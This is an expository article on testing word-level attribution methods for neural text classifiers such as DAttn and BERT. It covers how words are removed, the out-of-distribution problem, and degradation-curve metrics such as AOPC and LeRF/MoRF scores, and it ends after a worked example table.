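# Testing word-level explanations of neural text classifiers: degradation curves, post-hoc accuracy and their limits

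## Word-level explanations and what makes one faithful

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a review as positive or negative, or a pair of questions as having the same meaning or different meanings. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular text received its label. A word-level explanation is meant to show why, one text at a time, by giving each word a score for how much it contributed to the classifier's decision. Researchers call this list of scores an attribution, and software often displays it as coloured highlighting.

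Attributions are easy to produce, and there are dozens of methods for it, but the methods give different answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Anyone who wants to rely on an attribution therefore needs a way to test it. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021) is a typical example of such testing, and scores five explanation methods on two classifiers with three measures.

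### From text to probabilities

A classifier is a function that maps a sequence of tokens $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to a probability $p(c \mid x)$ for each class $c$, with the probabilities summing to one. The predicted class $y$ is the one with the highest probability. The network first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers, and all later computation uses these vectors. An attribution for $x$ is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ stands for the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction.

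A token can be only part of a word. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces and split any word outside it into several pieces, so *unplayable* might become *un*, *play* and *able*. An attribution method run on such a model scores the pieces, but readers want scores for words, so the piece scores have to be combined. The rule used to combine them can change the ranking. If the three pieces score 0.1 each, adding them gives *unplayable* a score of 0.3 and ranks it above a one-piece word that scores 0.2, while averaging them gives it 0.1 and ranks it below.

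### Two classifiers: DAttn and BERT

*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) introduced the decomposable attention model (DAttn), a small network designed to decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. In the paper's motivating example, the first sentence says that Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning, and the second is *Bob is awake*. Matching *Bob* with *Bob* and *cannot sleep* with *awake* is enough to see the entailment. The network therefore begins by computing, for every word, a weighted average of the words in the other sentence, with the largest weights on the best matches. A small feed-forward network then turns each word and its matched average into a comparison vector. The model sums these vectors for each sentence and passes the two sums to a final classifier. The basic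 version ignores word order, so it wrongly judged that a sentence in which horses pull a carriage with a dog in it entails one in which the dog does the pulling. Removing a word from this version deletes that word's comparison vector and shifts the averages computed for words in the other sentence, but leaves the comparison vectors of the word's neighbours unchanged.

The base version of BERT, which Chen and colleagues used, has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, compared with about 11 million in their DAttn. Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The main task was to predict 15% of the tokens, most of them replaced with a special mask token, from the context on both sides. To turn BERT into a classifier, an engineer adds one output layer and continues the training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. A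 sentence pair goes in as a single sequence with a classification token in front, and the output layer receives only that token's final vector. BERT's parts also depend on one another much more than DAttn's do, because every layer recomputes each token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens, so removing one word can change the representation of every other word.

### How methods produce attributions

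Some models, such as linear classifiers, need no separate explanation because anyone can inspect their coefficients, one per word. For networks such as DAttn and BERT, researchers mostly use post-hoc methods, which explain a model's predictions after training. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, divide explanations into those that treat the model as a black box, varying the input and recording the output, and those that use its internal structure. They also distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour, from local ones, which concern a single input, as the attributions described here do.

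The simplest post-hoc method leaves out one word at a time. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measure the importance of a piece of the representation by how much erasing it harms the model's decision. For single words, the score can be the drop in the probability of label $y$, $p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. This method fails when words are redundant. If a review contains both *awful* and *dreadful*, and either would suffice for the negative label, leaving out one changes little, so both score near zero.

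*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which removes words from the text in random combinations. LIME runs the classifier on many of these variants and fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to variants close to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

Integrated gradients needs access to the network's gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input number changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline input $x'$, which for text can be the zero embedding vector, and accumulate the gradient of the output $F$ along a straight line to the real input:

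$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $i$ indexes the numbers in the embeddings, and a word's score is the sum of the values for its embedding. The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output on the text and the output on the baseline.

Other methods learn which words to keep. L2X, introduced in *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), trains a selector network over a whole data set to pick the $k$ words of each text that carry the most information about the classifier's output. During training, a second network, separate from the classifier, makes predictions from the picked words. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this network as a surrogate trained to match the original model. The picked words may therefore be enough for the surrogate but not for the classifier.

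Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) adds noise inside the network. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) developed it for images in *Restricting the Flow*. In the version that Chen and colleagues adopted, an optimiser adjusts the noise separately for each input to let through as little information as possible while keeping the classification score high. A region's score is then the number of bits that still pass. A score of zero guarantees that the prediction does not need the region, but Schulz and colleagues note that the network might still use the region's information when no noise is added.

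IMASK and GMASK come from the 2021 study. IMASK learns, for one input at a time, a probability of keeping each word, so that the classifier's prediction on the kept words matches its prediction on the full text. *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) gave Chen and colleagues the idea, but it uses word masks to make the classifier itself more accurate and easier to interpret. GMASK groups words from both sentences, so that it can keep or drop *guitar* in one sentence and *banjo* in the other together. A word's score is $\sum_g \phi(g)\,\psi(g)$, where $\phi(g)$ is the word's probability of belonging to group $g$ and $\psi(g)$ is the probability of selecting that group. To save computation, GMASK runs only on the ten words that IMASK ranks highest.

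### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights, the numbers by which a network such as BERT mixes information from different tokens, would take less extra computation to use as scores, since the network already produces them. Researchers dispute whether they explain anything, and Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) recount the debate in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that faithful attention weights should correlate with gradient-based and leave-one-out scores, and that different weights should produce different predictions. Neither held in their experiments. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights while leaving the rest of the trained model unchanged, which breaks the link between the two. They instead trained whole models with alternative weights and concluded that the earlier work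 had not ruled out attention as an explanation, though they partly accepted the finding about weak correlation. Lopardo and colleagues side with the sceptics after deriving exact formulas for a simplified one-layer model, in which gradients and LIME capture useful information that the attention weights miss. Attention and LIME can also differ widely in practice. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) list the ten most important words in a restaurant review according to BERT's attention and according to LIME on the same model. The two lists share only the word *enough*, and the attention list includes a full stop. This does not show which list is wrong. Attention weights are probably best treated as another candidate attribution that needs the same tests as the rest.

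### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, or by its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. These two qualities have little to do with each other, and in 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg urged language researchers to distinguish them.

An invented example shows how an explanation can convince readers without being faithful. Suppose a hotel chain trains a classifier on its reviews, and in the training data guests mention the manager almost only when they complain. The classifier learns only to label a review negative when it contains the word *manager*. For the review "The room was filthy and the manager ignored us", an explanation method highlights *filthy* and *ignored*. Readers would accept that explanation, but it is false, because the classifier would give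 the same label to "The room was spotless and the manager thanked us". A faithful explanation would put all the weight on *manager*, but most readers would think the method was broken.

An explanation that looks strange can expose a fault in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME gave high scores to *Posting*, *Host* and *Re*, which have no bearing on religion. *Posting*, a word from the message headers, occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Someone who dismissed the explanation because it looked strange would have missed evidence that the classifier was relying on an accident of the data.

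Specialists make this mistake too. Chen and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences in which a man plays an electric guitar on stage and a man plays banjo on the floor. DAttn correctly labels the pair a contradiction. An attribution over individual words ranks *man*, *banjo*, *guitar* and *a* highest. Chen and colleagues call it untrustworthy because *man* and *a* are "intuitively" irrelevant, which is a judgement of plausibility. DAttn sums a comparison vector for every word, including *man*, so a match between *man* and *man* could well affect the result, for instance by counting against the neutral label. Intuition cannot settle whether it does, because that depends on how the network works.

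### Why there is no answer key

Researchers know the true attribution for a trained network only on special data sets in which they have planted the answer themselves, so elsewhere they cannot check an explanation by comparing it with the true one. Schulz and colleagues give an example from image classification. When an explanation of a picture of a locomotive highlights the rails, the network may really be recognising trains by their tracks, or the explanation may be inaccurate, and the highlighting looks the same in both cases.

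A single true attribution may not always exist. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 1. Integrated gradients credits all of it to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages their effects, credits half to each. Leaving out one input at a time gives each a full 1, because removing either reduces the output to zero. The three methods disagree even though each calculation is correct and the function is completely known. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the first two methods "somewhat subjective".

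They hoped to settle such choices with axioms, general properties that any attribution method should have. Axioms rule out some methods but don't settle the choice. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and they give four other sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. A user still has to accept the axioms, and a proof about a method does not show which words BERT relied on in a given review.

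To test an attribution, researchers remove the words it ranks highest, run the classifier again, and count a large fall in the predicted class's probability as evidence that the classifier had been using those words. Sundararajan and colleagues considered tests of this kind but distrusted them, because the results could not show whether the cause was the altered input, a fault in the model or a fault in the attribution method. A sentence missing its main words is unlike the training data, so the probability may fall for that reason alone.

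## Choosing how to remove a word

Neural classifiers have no built-in way to leave a word out. To remove *filthy* from "The room was filthy and the manager ignored us", we can either delete it and close the gap or put something in its place, and the predicted probability depends on which we choose. The table shows what a classifier receives under each removal operation.

| Removal operation | What the classifier receives | What the evaluator needs |
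|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The room was and the manager ignored us | Nothing special |
| Whitespace | The room was &nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp; and the manager ignored us | Nothing special |
| Mask token | The room was (mask token) and the manager ignored us | A mask token in the vocabulary |
| Padding or unknown-word token | The room was (padding token) and the manager ignored us | A token of that kind in the vocabulary |
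| Zero embedding | Nine positions, the fourth holding a vector of zeros | Access to the embeddings |
| Attention mask | The whole sentence, but no token takes information from *filthy* | A transformer and access to its attention |
| Averaging over replacements | "The room was clean and …", "The room was small and …" and so on, each weighted by its likelihood | A language model and many runs of the classifier |

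Deletion works on every classifier, including one that an evaluator can access only by sending it text, and LIME usually removes words this way. However, deleting *filthy* puts *was* directly before *and*, and moves every later word forward one place. The basic DAttn ignores word order, so the shift doesn't affect it, but BERT adds a vector for each token's position, so its input changes for every word after the gap. Replacing a word with whitespace often has the same effect as deleting it. BERT's tokenizer discards extra spaces, so it produces the same tokens whether *filthy* is blanked out or deleted. GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019, has tokens for spaces, so the blank remains in its input.

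The mask token keeps the other words in their places, and its embedding is well trained because BERT's pre-training used it throughout. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless left the token out of its experiments because classifiers are not fine-tuned on it. BERT's pre-training also masked at most 15% of the tokens in a text, but some removal tests mask half or more. DAttn has no masked pre-training, so a mask token added to its vocabulary would have an arbitrary embedding. GPT-2 has neither a mask token nor a padding token, so *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) used the end-of-sequence token instead. That token separates documents in GPT-2's training data, so placing it mid-sentence probably weakens the link between the words on either side, as well as removing a word.

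Padding tokens bring short texts up to a common length, so they normally appear only at the end of a text and are out of place in the middle of a sentence. An unknown-word token suits an older model with a fixed list of whole words, because the model will have been trained on that token in place of rare words. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so it hardly ever uses the token. Setting the word's embedding to zero avoids the choice of token, but a vector of zeros may still be unlike anything in the training data. It also doesn't fully empty the position in BERT, because the network still adds the position's own vector.

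Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, introduced the attention mask as a removal operation. The mask zeroes the attention weights from all other tokens to the removed token and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. This is similar to deleting the token, except that the remaining words keep their original positions.

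### When the remaining text is strange

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a sentiment classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 for its predicted class. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, the probability fell to 0.890. A leave-one-out score would credit that comma with nearly nine percentage points, though it has no bearing on whether the film is fun. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the unusual input, citing a 2016 finding by Hendrycks and Gimpel that networks tend to be less confident on inputs unlike their training data. This out-of-distribution problem is one reason Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted removal tests.

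A model can also assign a high probability to its original prediction when the remaining text makes little sense. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input, recomputing the importance of the remaining words each time, for as long as the model kept its prediction. They used beam search, which tries several deletion orders at once, to find the shortest input that preserved the prediction. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about the inventor. It gave the same correct answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

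The same thing happened on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In one pair, the first sentence was about a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second was "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. When the second sentence was cut to the single word "dancing", the model still predicted contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706. On average, Feng and colleagues could cut the second sentence to 1.5 words, and the questions about paragraphs to 2.3, without changing the prediction.

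They then showed people the shortened inputs. Human accuracy fell from 76% to 28% on pairs labelled entailment, and on the questions, a score measuring overlap with the right answer fell from 81 to 32. Accuracy on neutral pairs only fell from 55% to 53%, so the evidence that the shortened texts had become meaningless is much weaker there. When people chose between a shortened input and one of the same length made by deleting words at random, they split almost evenly on most tasks.

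Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Models are trained to assign high probability to the right label on real texts, but not to be unsure about nonsense. This may be only part of the explanation. When they gave DAttn 150 SNLI inputs that had been shortened using a different network, it chose the same label as that network 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among three labels. Two networks with different designs are unlikely to share random quirks, so some of the leftover words probably carry a signal that both models learned from the data. Other researchers had already found that SNLI's second sentences contain accidental clues to the label. Feng and colleagues cite that work but still attribute most of the effect to poor uncertainty estimates.

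Removing several words in turn raises another problem, because importance scores computed on the whole text may not describe the text with a few words missing. In their experiments, one question was about a company that won a free advertisement, and removing a single other word changed *advertisement* from the most important word to the least important.

To remedy this, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models to spread their probability evenly over the labels when given one of these leftovers. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed the same or rose slightly. The average length of the reduced texts rose from 1.5 to 2.2 words on SNLI and from 2.3 to 5.0 on the questions. The question about Tesla, for example, was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

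### Averaging over likely replacements

Kim and colleagues tried to avoid strange texts altogether. Instead of asking what the classifier does when word $i$ is missing, they ask what it does on average when some other likely word stands there:

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{w \in V} p(y \mid x_{i \to w}) \, q(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with $w$ in position $i$, and $q$ is the probability that BERT, used as a language model, assigns to $w$ in that position. They call this input marginalization. In the sentence about great fun, replacing the comma with *a* gives 0.977 and replacing it with *not* gives 0.457. But BERT's probability for *not* in that position is only 0.002, so it barely affects the average. The word's score is the log-odds of the class on the original text minus the log-odds of this average.

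The full sum requires 30,522 runs of the classifier for every token. Kim and colleagues skip any replacement with a probability below 0.00001, which leaves an average of 791 replacements per token and gives scores that correlate at 0.9999 with the full calculation. A twenty-token sentence still needs about 16,000 runs. A threshold of 0.001 leaves 33, with a correlation of 0.993, and would be good enough for most purposes.

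On film reviews, the method gave words that people had tagged as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when the replacement was a padding token. We would expect this if the padding token had been inflating the scores of unimportant words, although that assumes the classifier ignores words people consider neutral. Kim and colleagues also replaced the top-scored words one after another, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the class's probability, where a smaller area means a faster fall. The area was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for the padding token. The differences are small, and the test favours their method because both replace words with BERT's suggestions, and an attribution has an advantage in a test that uses the same removal operation.

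A deeper problem is that the sum includes the original word. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was a complete waste of time" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but would give it 0.20 with any other word in place of *waste*. If the language model is 90% sure that the missing word is *waste*, the average is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.875$. Removing the word the classifier relies on lowers the probability by only 0.075, because the rest of the sentence makes that word easy to guess.

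The scores also depend on a language model that is separate from the classifier. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned this model on film reviews, the score of *film* in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of *movie* from 0.631 to 0.321. The classifier had not changed, so neither had its reliance on those words. Kim and colleagues regard the new scores as an improvement, and the scores do look more sensible.

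### Which operation disturbs a model least

Hase and colleagues compared five operations: deletion, the mask token, the zero embedding, the attention mask and averaging over replacements. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same design but longer pre-training, on SNLI and on the film reviews of SST-2, ten times each with different random seeds. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Since the choice of tokens did not depend on the operation, they took lower accuracy as a sign that the operation itself had produced stranger inputs.

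The mask token and the attention mask did best. The better of the two beat the third-best operation by up to 1.6 points on SNLI and 2.4 on SST-2 for BERT, and by up to 5.5 on SNLI and 4.7 on SST-2 for RoBERTa. The zero embedding was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Averaging over replacements was regularly more than ten points worse than the best operation, even though it is meant to keep the text natural.

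That last comparison is not quite like for like. For the other operations, Hase and colleagues made ten random removals per text and took the majority label, which would be expected to raise accuracy. They made only one for averaging, because it was over ten times slower. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If a language model fills most of a negative review with pleasant, ordinary words, the text is fluent but contains false evidence, and a classifier can mislabel it even if it resembles the training data. The comparison between the mask token and the zero embedding doesn't have this problem, since neither adds any words.

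Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when inputs are altered so that they no longer resemble the training data, an evaluator cannot tell whether performance falls because of that shift or because information was lost. Hase and colleagues think this objection is insufficient when the subject is one particular trained model. They reason that changing the words still caused that model's output to change, and that training on the altered text would have produced a different model.

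Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on an input unlike any of that data, the model's output depends heavily on factors people did not mean to ask about, such as the random starting weights. They call an explanation based on such outputs socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it communicates something other than what people expect.

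Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Removing the only word leaves a lone mask token, which the classifier never saw in training. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the classifier gives *awful* a 0.95 probability of being negative, whichever random seed it is trained from. With one seed, it might give the lone mask token 0.90, so *awful* scores 0.05. With another, it might give the mask token 0.30, so *awful* scores 0.65, even though the classifier has learned the same thing about the word both times. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that random seeds also affect predictions on ordinary texts, so the argument is one of degree.

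### Training on texts with words missing

Their remedy is counterfactual training, in which they add to each training batch a copy of every example that keeps its label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. BERT models trained this way on SNLI were up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with words missing. The choice of operation hardly mattered for these models. The only significant difference they report was 2.2 points, between the attention mask and the zero embedding with 80% of the tokens removed. They therefore recommend the attention mask or the mask token for an ordinary model, and also allow deletion for a model with counterfactual training.

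The training lowers accuracy by about 0.7 points on average over six data sets, and it changes the scores that explanations receive. The table shows BERT's accuracy and the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations. Comprehensiveness is how many points the predicted class's probability drops when the top-scored words are removed.

| Data set | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, counterfactual training | LIME's comprehensiveness, standard | LIME's comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
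|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8 | 85.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| BoolQ | 74.2 | 73.8 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.8 | 57.4 | 47.6 | 34.0 |
| MultiRC | 69.0 | 67.8 | 39.8 | 28.6 |
| FEVER | 89.7 | 89.7 | 33.9 | 22.1 |

LIME loses between 7 and 16 points on every data set. Hase and colleagues conclude that part of the usual score comes from the strangeness of the input, because a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme on texts it has never learned to handle. Their results with random search, which tries up to 1,000 random sets of words on the classifier and keeps the best, support this. On SNLI, the search found small sets of words that made the standard model 1.5 points more confident, on average, than the whole text did. Feng and colleagues saw something similar when they cut questions down to "did". After counterfactual training,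 the best sets that random search found left the model 15 points less confident than the whole text did.

The comparison is still between two different networks, and a network that spreads its reliance over more words would also be less affected by removing a few of them. Edin and colleagues list this study among eleven whose comparisons between models may mislead for that reason. Not every score got worse either, and on SNLI the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients rose from 34 to 43. So the table probably shows that strange inputs have an effect, but not how large it is.

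Hase and colleagues also introduced a method that searches directly for the words that score best on the metrics. It starts ten searches from random sets of words, swaps kept words for removed ones, and accepts a swap only if the score improves. When each method was allowed 1,000 passes through the network, this was the only one that consistently beat random search, and it beat LIME's comprehensiveness by up to 20.8 points. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency, the drop when only the top words remain, in nine of ten comparisons.

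In 2020, De Cao and colleagues objected to a related kind of search, using the example of a model that decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A search for the fewest digits that preserve the answer returns a single 8, though the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, not the search. That is fair, but their own search optimises similar scores, so the top-scoring words may not include every word the model used.

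Oddly, this remedy also conflicts with the one from 2018. Feng and colleagues train a model to give low-confidence predictions on texts with most of the words removed, while Hase and colleagues train it to predict the original label. Hase and colleagues defend the label by pointing out that a well-trained model will learn how likely each label is given the remaining evidence, so its confidence will be low when there is little of it. Their random removals leave meaningful words in many of the copies, whereas Feng and colleagues trained on shortened texts chosen because the model was wrongly confident about them.

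Random removals also don't quite match those in a test, because an explanation method chooses words deliberately. Hase and colleagues would have preferred to train on texts shortened by real explanations, but that could require up to 1,000 times as many passes through the network. When they tried it to a limited extent, for example only in the last round of training, the scores were sometimes similar to those of standard models. An evaluator who can train the model has good reason to train it on random removals. If the classifier already exists and can't be retrained, the evaluator can at least remove random words with each available operation and see which reduces accuracy least.

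### Removal in recent studies

The mask token remains a common choice. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, used it to test explanations of BERT models that detect dementia from speech transcripts. They compared two ways of getting a prediction from the same network. The standard classifier predicts from the final vector of the classification token. The other, DAPF, adds the sentence "Patient has diagnosis" followed by a mask token to the transcript, has BERT predict the hidden word, and counts words such as *dementia* or *disordered* as a positive diagnosis. A third model received the added sentence but predicted in the standard way.

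DAPF was slightly more accurate on the 48 test transcripts, at 83% against 81% for the other two, but its explanations did worse. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde scored the words with integrated gradients and masked the 20% that pointed most strongly to dementia. The predicted probability of dementia fell by 0.006 for DAPF, 0.014 for the standard classifier and 0.043 for the classifier with the added sentence. With half the words masked, DAPF's probability rose by 0.032. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, citing Hase and colleagues, warn that effects at that level of masking may reflect how strange the input has become.

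They suspect DAPF's way of making predictions, or how the attributions behave when one position decides everything. The removal operation could also be to blame. DAPF makes its diagnosis at the mask token, which appears once per transcript during fine-tuning. Masking half the words in a transcript adds many more of these tokens, which may disturb DAPF in a way that wouldn't affect a classifier that makes its prediction elsewhere. Repeating the test with deletion or an attention mask would help to show whether the removal operation is responsible.

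Their second test, insertion, shows how much detail an evaluator has to give. It starts from a text with the chosen words masked and measures how much the probability rises when they are restored. If this were exactly the reverse of the deletion test, the two results would be equal, but for the standard classifier at 20% the insertion figure is 0.081 and the deletion figure is 0.014. The insertion test presumably started from a different text, perhaps one with more words masked.

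Some current work avoids removing words. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) fine-tuned text-generating models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families as classifiers, then compared each attribution with GPT-4.1's ranking of the important words. People who ranked the words of 100 texts per data set agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1. Comparing rankings creates no strange inputs, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a removal operation. However, GPT-4.1 ranked the words from the text and its label, without access to the classifier, so the comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

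## Removing words in order of importance: degradation curves and their scores

Once an evaluator has chosen a removal operation, the rest of the test consists of removing words in the order the attribution gives and recording what the classifier does. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, ran such a test on BERT in roughly these steps:

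1. Run the explanation method on a text to get a score for every word.
2. Sort the words from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Remove the top word, or the top few per cent of the words.
4. Run the classifier on what remains, and record the probability of the class it predicted for the whole text.
5. Go back to step 3 for the next words, until none are left or the test reaches a limit set in advance.
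6. At each step, average the recorded probabilities over all the test texts.

Plotting these averages against the share of words removed gives a degradation curve. The curve should fall steeply at first if the attribution has identified the words the classifier relies on. The test doesn't require correct labels, because it tracks whichever class the classifier predicted.

The evaluator normally sorts the words once, using scores computed on the whole text. A ranking that is right for the whole text can become wrong once some words have been removed, as happened with Feng and colleagues' question about a free advertisement.

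The curve is also unaffected by the size of the scores, as long as the order of the words stays the same. An attribution that gives one word 0.9 and another 0.1 produces the same curve as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The sign matters, because a word with a negative score counts against the predicted class and belongs at the end of the list. Some methods that report only how strongly a word affects the output may put such a word near the top, and removing it then raises the probability of that class.

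### Origins in image classification

The procedure comes from research on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective way to compare heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture by their importance to a network's decision. They divided each picture into squares of nine by nine pixels, ranked the squares by the heatmap, and replaced them one after another with random pixel values. They called this order "most relevant first", or MoRF. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the network's output along the way:

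$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the picture with its top $k$ squares replaced, $f$ is the network's score for the predicted class, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all pictures. A curve that falls early leaves a large area above it, so a higher AOPC is better.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, about 16% of each picture, and repeated the random replacement ten times. With 5,040 pictures from each data set, two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, had the highest AOPC on all three data sets. On one data set, sensitivity maps, which use the size of the gradient but not its sign, did worse than removing squares in random order. Without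 a random baseline, an evaluator could have mistaken a positive AOPC for success.

Heatmaps beat the random order by much more on ImageNet, where pictures tend to show distinct objects, than on two collections of cluttered scenes. Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so no small set of squares is decisive. Texts also vary in how widely the evidence is spread.

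MoRF mainly tests the top of the ranking. If a heatmap ranks the important squares first but orders the rest at random, the random order will hardly affect the score of a test that stops after removing 16% of the picture. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore also removed pixels from the bottom of the ranking upwards, an order called "least relevant first" (LeRF). A good attribution should produce a LeRF curve that stays high until near the end.

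Ancona and colleagues also found that the best method can depend on how many features the test removes. In one comparison, occlusion, which scores each pixel by the effect of removing it alone, caused the faster change at first, but after about 20 pixels integrated gradients had the larger effect. They conclude that occlusion better describes each feature in isolation, whereas integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of several features.

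Schulz and colleagues, who developed IBA for images, measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves and called it the degradation score. They noted that removing a tile can disrupt a network even if the tile contained nothing meaningful, so a steep MoRF curve is ambiguous by itself. Both curves come from damaged pictures, so some of this disruption should cancel out, but probably not all of it, because the two orders damage different parts of the picture.

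### From pictures to sentences

The 2021 study of DAttn and BERT by Chen and colleagues used both scores. For AOPC, they removed the ten top-scored words one at a time, so the share of the text removed varied across their four data sets. Ten words are nearly half of a sentence pair on three of the data sets, where sentences average 10 to 12 words, but less than a quarter on MRPC, where sentences are twice as long.

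The degradation score avoids this because it runs from the whole text to the removal of every word. Chen and colleagues first rescale the probability after removing $\rho$ per cent of the words:

$$S(x_\rho) = \frac{p(y \mid x_\rho) - p(y \mid x_o)}{p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_o)}$$

Here $x_o$ is the text with everything removed. The rescaled curve starts at 1 for the whole text and ends at 0 for the empty one. The degradation score is the area between the two curves:

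$$\int_0^{100} \frac{S^{L}(x_\rho) - S^{M}(x_\rho)}{100} \, d\rho$$

where $S^L$ is the LeRF curve and $S^M$ is the MoRF curve. If the curves stay between 0 and 1, the score can't exceed 1, and a negative score means that removing the supposedly unimportant words did more damage. The curves don't have to stay in that range. If the classifier is almost as confident about an empty text as about the whole one, the denominator is close to zero and small changes in probability become very large. Chen and colleagues average the probabilities over all the test texts before rescaling, which stops a single such text from dominating the result, but the problem remains if the averages themselves are close.

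### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment classifier's output for "a moving superb film" depends only on whether the words *moving* and *superb* are present. It gives the positive class a probability of 0.95 if both words remain, 0.90 if one remains and 0.55 if neither does. Ranking A orders the words *superb, moving, a, film*, and ranking B orders them *superb, a, film, moving*. The table shows the probability of the positive class as we remove the words in each order.

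| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, MoRF | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Ranking A, LeRF | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Ranking B, MoRF | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Ranking B, LeRF | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

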